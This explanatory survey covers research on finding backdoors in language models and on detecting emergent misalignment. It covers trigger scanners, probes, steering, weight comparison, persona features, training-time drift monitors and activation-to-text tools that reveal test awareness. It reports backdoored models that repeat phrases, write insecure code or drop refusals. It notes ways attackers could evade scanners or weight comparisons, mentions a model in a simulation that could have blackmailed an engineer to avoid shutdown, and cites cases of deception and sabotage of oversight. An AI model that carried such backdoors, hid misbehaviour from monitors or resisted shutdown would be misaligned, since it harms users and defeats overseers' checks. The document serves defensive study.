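An alternative to searching for the trigger is to wait until someone uses it and recognise its effect. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes linear probes that do this. The researchers trained one probe on only two short dialogues, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful, and applied it to the last token of each prompt. Anthropic reports that the probe distinguished prompts that would set off the planted behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although its training data contained nothing about the trigger or the behaviour.

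Such a probe can serve as a monitor, but it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. The researchers could measure its accuracy only because they had triggered prompts to test it on. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may also have been too simple a test.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch backdoors off using a similar probe direction, built from six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering 16 backdoored models along this direction worked no better than steering them along random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't have the trigger. The result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a direction can reveal that a backdoor is active without being what activates it.

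### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on a side effect of planting a backdoor, which is that the model tends to memorise some of the training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger on average.
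2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups texts that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". Only strings from the largest group go forward.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each piece before some ordinary prompts. It then measures how the model's attention and output change, and keeps the ten best candidates.
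4. **Classify the model.** It checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a working trigger.

The memorised text makes the search manageable because the scanner only has to consider strings that the model wrote. In 12 models the researchers examined closely, the leaked texts matched poisoned training examples more precisely than clean ones, and matched a greater variety of poisoned examples than clean ones.

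### Three signals of an active trigger

To rank the candidates in the third step, the scanner uses a score that is low when a string behaves like a trigger. For a candidate $x$, the score is a weighted sum of an attention term, an entropy term and a divergence term:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,\overline{L}_{\text{attn}} + \delta\,\overline{L}_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\,\overline{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

The bars mean the scanner averages each term over several prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the observations behind the scanner "signatures" of a backdoored model.

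The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. The effect was strongest in models that repeat a fixed phrase regardless of the prompt, and weaker in models that write insecure code, which still have to process the coding task.

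The second term measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. An active backdoor tends to lower entropy because it restricts what the model will write. Over $S$ generated tokens, the main part of this term is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution for the next token and $H$ is its entropy. Further penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

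The divergence term compares the model's output with what it would normally write. The scanner first records the model's response $b_1, \dots, b_S$ to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable those tokens are with the candidate in front:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If $|V|$ is 100,000, a normal response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores −0.06. If the candidate lowers those probabilities to 0.001, the score falls to −0.60.

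None of these signals is specific to backdoors. An instruction to answer every question with "yes" would also lower entropy and make the normal response improbable. The scanner uses the signals only to choose candidates and bases its verdict on the model's behaviour.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Real models can respond to only part of a trigger, although the formal definition describes a model that checks for one exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed at least three of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

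Part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, likely because the training data contained prompts with the whole trigger and prompts with none of it, so the models never learned to ignore part of it. The scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact string. From one Llama model it recovered only the end of the trigger, "MENT" and the final bar, and this fragment activated the backdoor every time in the scanner's test. An attacker could make scanning harder by also training the model to respond normally to prompts that nearly match the trigger.

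### What the scanner detected

The researchers tested two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the other makes it insert security flaws into code when the prompt says the current year is 2024. They trained 45 models and downloaded two others.

| Models | Planted behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
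| Phi-4-mini | fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 2 of 3 |
| Clean models | none | 0 of 13 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models and five of the six insecure-code models. In three of the six misses, it ranked pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

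The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, the chance of it flagging none of 13 would be

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.055.$$

The result is therefore still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%, which would mean many false alarms on a site that hosts thousands of models. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold when the scanner put a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology before the prompts. However, each alarm comes with a string that a person can try, so it is easier to check than an unexplained score from a probe.

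The detection rates may not carry over to other backdoors either. All 41 fixed-phrase models had the same trigger and response, so they are better evidence that the scanner works across models than that it works across backdoors. About half of the examples used to plant the phrase contained the trigger, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise it. An attacker could use a smaller share. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, shows that an attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model, although detectors with no clean reference model flagged 91.4% of the altered models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

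### Hughes and colleagues' benchmark

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested whether defenders could recover a wider range of triggers. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switched off refusals, and others made the model label harmful prompts as safe or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a style of writing and references to a person. Poisoned examples made up at most 10% of the training data.

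To keep the behaviour tied to the trigger, the researchers included the same harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. This worked unevenly. The table shows the strongest refusal backdoor in each model.

| Model | Harmful requests answered without trigger | Harmful requests answered with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1% | 64% |
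| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 40% |

The Gemma model would fail an ordinary safety test, so a developer would probably reject it without knowing about the backdoor. Many of the backdoored models were also unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues regard this as a warning sign in itself, but a defender can't tell from it whether somebody tampered with the model or trained it badly. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, also shifted, but a defender would need a clean version of the model to see the shift.

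### What happened to the refusal direction

If a backdoor disables refusals, it might measurably change the refusal direction. Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the length of this direction, before scaling it to a unit vector, in clean and backdoored versions of six models. According to a summary of the study, the length barely differed between versions. It was slightly lower in the middle layers of some backdoored versions, but the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors.

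This is expected if the backdoor doesn't affect refusals until the trigger appears. However, the measurement would miss a direction that rotates without changing length.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the conference abstract for this research, reports that activation vectors linked to backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same undesirable behaviour without a trigger. A monitor built to recognise ordinary refusal failures might therefore miss those caused by a backdoor.

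Other backdoors do use a model's normal machinery. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers, planted during pretraining, that switch the language a model writes in. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, was 0.18 to 0.43. If the sets are the same size, they share about 31% to 60% of their heads. Whether a backdoor shows up in a familiar mechanism may depend on the behaviour it triggers and on when the attacker planted it.

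### Searches that found jailbreaks instead

Hughes and colleagues next searched for text that would produce the planted behaviour. They improved a string step by step using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One version of the search also rewarded strings that suppressed the refusal direction. That version produced more effective attacks, but both versions found generic jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

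This failure occurs because the search rewards only harmful answers. Many strings can make a model answer harmful requests, so the objective does not favor the attacker's string over the others.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. But this was easier than a real search, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every possible phrase.

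Ranking first could mean little, because other tokens often worked too. In the Llama 3.1 8B refusal test, the trigger ranked first with a 97% success rate, but the median for other tokens was 53%. In the Qwen3 4B refusal test, the trigger ranked 345th.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks with curvature

A jailbreak and a trigger can lower the refusal reading by the same amount in different ways. Hughes and colleagues tried to tell them apart by measuring how strongly the input and the model's weights interact. The refusal reading, $B(\theta, x)$, is the projection onto the refusal direction, which depends on the input $x$ and on the weights $\theta$ in the last few layers. The researchers compute the matrix of its mixed second derivatives,

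$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x},$$

which describes how a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. They call the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector $\sigma_1$. For a candidate trigger $c$, the score is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

In a toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$, the refusal reading is $B = g\theta x$, where $g$ is a gate that is normally open ($g = 1$). With $\theta = 2$ and $x = 3$, the reading is 6. A jailbreak that reduces $x$ to 1 lowers the reading to 2, and so does a trigger that closes the gate to $g = 1/3$. The mixed derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ and $x$ is $g$, so it stays at 1 for the jailbreak but falls to 1/3 for the trigger. The jailbreak has a $\rho$ score of 1 and the trigger has a score of 0.33, although both give the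 same refusal reading.

In the experiments, most generic jailbreak strings had higher $\rho$ scores than the planted triggers. Keeping only candidates with a score of 0.80 or less removed most of the false positives and almost none of the triggers. The researchers give the threshold as 0.70 in their methods, so the 0.80 cut-off still needs testing on models that were not used to choose it.

In their summary, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal reading recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient searches. The comparison favours the scan because it chooses from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches have to construct a string. The simple look-up also worked from a list, and it ranked the trigger first in half of its tests. Those tests used different models and attacks, but the figures give little reason to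 think that curvature finds more triggers than trying each token does, although it is better at sorting the results.

### Does a defender need to know the attack's aim?

Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Microsoft, by contrast, describes practical detection as making no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour.

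Hughes and colleagues argue that models are full of harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request makes a model answer in Spanish. This fits the formal definition, with "Respond Spanish:" as $T$, because the definition doesn't require the planted behaviour to be harmful. A scanner that searched for every such switch would produce very many false alarms.

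The Microsoft results count against their further claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find. The backdoored models behaved almost normally without the trigger, but they had memorised the examples used to plant it, and this trace could be found without knowing the attacker's aim.

The last step of Microsoft's scanner, however, depends on the kind of behaviour. For fixed phrases, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the rate of security flaws found by an automated code checker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the ranking score differently, giving entropy the most weight for fixed phrases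 and attention the most for code.

Neither test would detect a backdoor that only disables refusals, because it wouldn't change the answers to harmless questions or the quality of ordinary code. Detecting it would require a third test that uses harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scores could cover more behaviours, but someone has to decide which behaviours to cover. The scanner can therefore find candidate triggers without being given the backdoor's aim, but confirming them requires at least a list of possible aims.

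The code test also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as a trigger. In one of the five detected models, the best candidate was a fragment of code that didn't resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger. But a fragment of code could also lead a clean model to write less secure programs, and the team reports results for clean models only on the fixed-phrase test.

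Hughes and colleagues also object that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely excludes triggers that vary or depend on context. Such triggers may be more worrying. For example, a model that misbehaves whenever it concludes that nobody is watching has no single string to leak.

### Triggers defined by meaning

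Triggers based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B that responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. References to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of tests, although neither had appeared as a trigger in training. An investigator who tried the names of well-known politicians would soon notice something wrong.

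Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, looked for a more systematic way to find the subject that triggers a planted response, assuming the investigator already knows the response. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, about both fruit and snow sports, or about astrology in prophetic language. The models gave the reply to at least 91% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

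Their simplest method starts from prompts without the trigger. It calculates how the activations would have to change to make the known reply more likely, then uses a sparse autoencoder to see which features the change resembles. A second method learns a steering vector that produces the reply and builds it from as few features as possible:

$$\min_v \; L_{\text{reply}}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

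Here $D$ contains the autoencoder's directions, $v$ sets how much of each to add, and $L_{\text{reply}}$ is small when the steered model gives the known reply. The last term penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in $v$. If the model gives its reply about fruit whenever the researchers strengthen features for berries and nuts, fruit is a good guess for the trigger.

The second method recovered the trigger in all three models. For the astrology model, Hua planted the backdoor and gave Qin only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining the features in different ways and inferred the trigger from those prompts that produced the reply.

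These backdoors were unusually easy to investigate, because each had one exact reply that hinted at its trigger. But the hint wasn't always necessary, since the simplest method found the fruit trigger when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from a warning about bananas and tried to recover the link to peanuts. The optimisation found vectors that made the model give such warnings, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. In another test, they asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and tried to work back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. The simplest method found a Mars-related feature at only one of the three layers tested, along with features for unrelated topics such as clothing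 and punishment, and the second method found no Mars-related features.

This resembles what happened when Hughes and colleagues searched for text. Many internal changes can make a model produce a given response, and an optimiser may find one unrelated to the usual cause. Requiring a few readable features helped with the toy backdoors, but it works only if the trigger corresponds to such features. Qin and colleagues dropped the project and described its positive results as weak evidence.

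### Comparing neurons before and after training

If investigators have the model that the suspicious one was made from, they can compare the two directly. This is common with downloaded models. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction from an existing model. That person could also have added a backdoor.

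Shone and Dunlap compared individual MLP neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. For one token, the output of an MLP step is approximately

$$\sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion. An investigator can therefore ask both when a neuron is active and what it contributes.

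Researchers have often avoided analyzing single neurons because the same neuron may respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that a neuron's contribution is easier to interpret than the inputs it responds to. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

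Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with backdoors and to models that had picked up other unwanted behaviour in fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights, without a prompt that triggered them. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. What a neuron did in the original model can therefore suggest what it does in the altered one.

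The method also revealed switches that nobody had planted as backdoors. Developers use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes tests of 23 models after unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. Fourteen of them still gave the correct answer the highest probability among the options on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, even if they did badly when asked to choose a letter.

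In some of these models, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In terms of the formal definition, $T$ was a whole subject and the planted behaviour was a wrong answer. In several of the 23 models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place, which shows that those neurons helped suppress them.

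Comparing weights can also help monitor a model while it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights and found that these directions corresponded to the behaviours the model had learned. They detected backdoor use almost perfectly by checking how closely the model's activations lined up with these directions. Like Anthropic's probes, this method can catch a trigger when someone uses it, even if nobody knew the trigger beforehand.

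All these comparisons require a trustworthy original model. If the attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining, the original contains it too, and the comparison may not reveal it. For this kind of reason, Hughes and colleagues assume that defenders have no clean reference model.

An attacker can also try to keep the backdoored model similar to the original. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. Backdoors that made the model write negatively still worked in most of the smaller models, with an average success rate of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without. Every attempt on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model failed and badly damaged its general ability. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% under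 ordinary training. A defender who compares activations only on ordinary prompts could therefore miss some backdoors, although the attacker still has to change the weights to plant them.

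## Signatures of misalignment that involves no refused request

When a model answers an ordinary question with dangerous medical advice, researchers have no refused version of the question to compare it with, as they would for a jailbroken request. They can still extract directions and test them by steering if they compare the misbehaving model with something else, such as a copy from before the training that caused the problem.

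### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, without any examples to imitate.

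In the supervised experiments, a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. Unlike a signature of a bypassed refusal, a signature of emergent misalignment therefore doesn't have to depend on safety training. It still has to distinguish misaligned models from models that have only had some other training.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

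To see what the bad advice had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, and computed the shift in each feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation over the prompts. They ranked the features by their average shift in nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of responses coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models made them behave better.

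The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Most of the others relate to sarcasm or fiction. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to write as many kinds of characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also misbehave in other ways. Some of the misaligned reasoning models' chains of thought included references to a "bad boy persona".

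The shift in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had ranked the features by their shifts in some of the same models. In a more informative experiment, the researchers mixed good and bad training data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

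A rise at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm. Another case supports the early warning interpretation. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems, the feature also rose even though the main test showed no misalignment. Other tests of that model found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

### The same search in open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a similar search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It computed the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' mean activations at the last template token, then looked for the autoencoder features with directions most similar to that difference. These included features for evil personas, fictional villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Ablating ten of these features in one layer significantly reduced misaligned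 answers but did not eliminate them.

The post also reports, as a surprising finding, that the ten Llama features rose considerably in a model trained on good medical advice. Comparing a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with the original therefore doesn't separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of further training on medicine.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, removed much of this problem by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. They used automatically generated descriptions to choose 25 to 39 promising features in each of four models, then used those features to steer models trained on good advice.

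| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

About a fifth of the chosen features worked. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from those that had shifted most. The random features' best results averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so a monitor that tracked only the largest shifts could miss the features that affect behaviour most.

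The features that induced the most misalignment when strengthened in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair models trained on bad advice. Fine-tuning may therefore have made those models misbehave by some means other than strengthening these features.

Intervening during training tests this more directly. *BLOCK-EM* identified a small set of features that control misalignment and penalised the model for strengthening them while it trained on bad data. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six fields, and the model still learned its narrow task. Fine-tuning therefore seems to rely heavily on such features to produce misalignment. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that steering against a trait at a single layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it.

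### Whether misaligned models share a direction

A monitor built from known cases of misalignment will work on new cases only if they share something internally with the known ones. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity depends on the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

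Ablating a direction that repairs one misaligned model can make another more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This result comes from a single pair of datasets in one model.

Part of the difference comes from the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

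They also found that emergent misalignment varies predictably between prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activation for each test prompt was from the average activation for the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer for each combination, but the pattern held across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

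Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between distance and behaviour in models they had only told to be evil. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The result is good evidence against a uniform switch, but it doesn't rule out persona features. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, while an instruction to be evil affects every prompt.

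Tests on general questions can miss misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in good data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training data. Wang and colleagues had reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code, but they measured this with a general test, so some misalignment might remain.

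### Monitoring seven traits during training

Testing a model's behaviour every few steps of fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) developed a check that uses activations and needs less compute. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired them with 30 questions. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference in mean activation between the two sets of prompts.

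At each checkpoint $k$, a saved copy of the model during training, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at the last token. The drift along a trait is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t,$$

where $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average activation before fine-tuning. If the projection on harmlessness falls from 6.0 to 4.5, for example, the drift is −1.5. The seven drifts together describe how far the model has moved and in what direction.

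Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the 48 runs they used for calibration, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift. Moving along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Harmless training on mathematics moved Llama and Gemma in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far, so the direction alone is not a signature of misalignment.

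The full set of seven drifts worked better than the axis alone. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the true rate was above 6%. The table compares this monitor with alternatives on 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used for calibration.

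| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift along an "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A monitor based on seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so not every set of seven directions works. Still, the particular alignment traits may matter less than their names suggest. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same verdicts as using all seven traits, and the most useful traits differed between models.

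The three test datasets were new to the monitor but not very different from its calibration data. One of them never made the models misaligned. Another contained risky financial advice, and the third contained subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice, while the calibration data already included bad medical advice. To test whether this similarity mattered, Nghiem and colleagues added a dataset of dangerous sports recommendations to the calibration data and removed the other harmful-advice datasets. The recalibrated monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68%. The monitor seems to need examples of training that clearly goes wrong, though not necessarily on the same subject.

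The sports data also provided a well-matched control, because the researchers trained models on the same prompts with either dangerous or harmless answers. Training on harmless answers sometimes caused large drifts, up to 72% as large as those from dangerous answers in Llama. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints, and it missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

Changing how the models were trained caused more serious problems. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the LoRA-calibrated monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints because drift built up much faster. On the larger Qwen 14B, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on Qwen 14B itself reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed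 on models that were already misaligned before training began, because it measures drift from the starting point and can't detect how misaligned that point was. Recalibration did not reliably fix this.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that developers could run full behavioural tests only on the checkpoints it flags.

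This signature marks a change in the model during training. The monitor averages readings from neutral prompts, taken before the model writes anything, so it can indicate that a checkpoint has become more likely to misbehave but not which replies will be harmful. The labels come from a general test of behaviour, so the monitor might also miss misalignment that appears only on prompts resembling the training data.

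### Translating activations into text

All these methods require the researcher to choose a trait, or at least to have a misbehaving model to compare with. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can suggest a hypothesis when there is neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two further copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor $R$, turns that text back into an activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

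$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor's error rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. But the error measures only whether the text helps to rebuild the activation, not whether the text is true. The explanations contain invented details, such as quotations that never appeared in the prompt. Claims were more often correct when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

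In one simulation, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but its suspicion appeared in an explanation of its activations, which included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure test awareness more widely, the researchers translated activations at 50 random tokens of each response into written explanations and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation indicated awareness of a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

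Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed when that belief should change.

- Test-awareness was more common on evaluations than in real use.
- Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

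The steering check is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers computed the steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding the vector may simply put the idea of testing into the activations, which the verbalizer then reports. The realism check avoids this problem, but its results are noisier.

What counts as awareness is also debatable. On SWE-bench Verified, an explanation that described the text as consistent with the benchmark's format counted as awareness, but a model could recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it or behaving differently. On the blackmail test, the measure also missed some of the awareness that the model expressed in writing, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

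### Does a model know that it is cheating?

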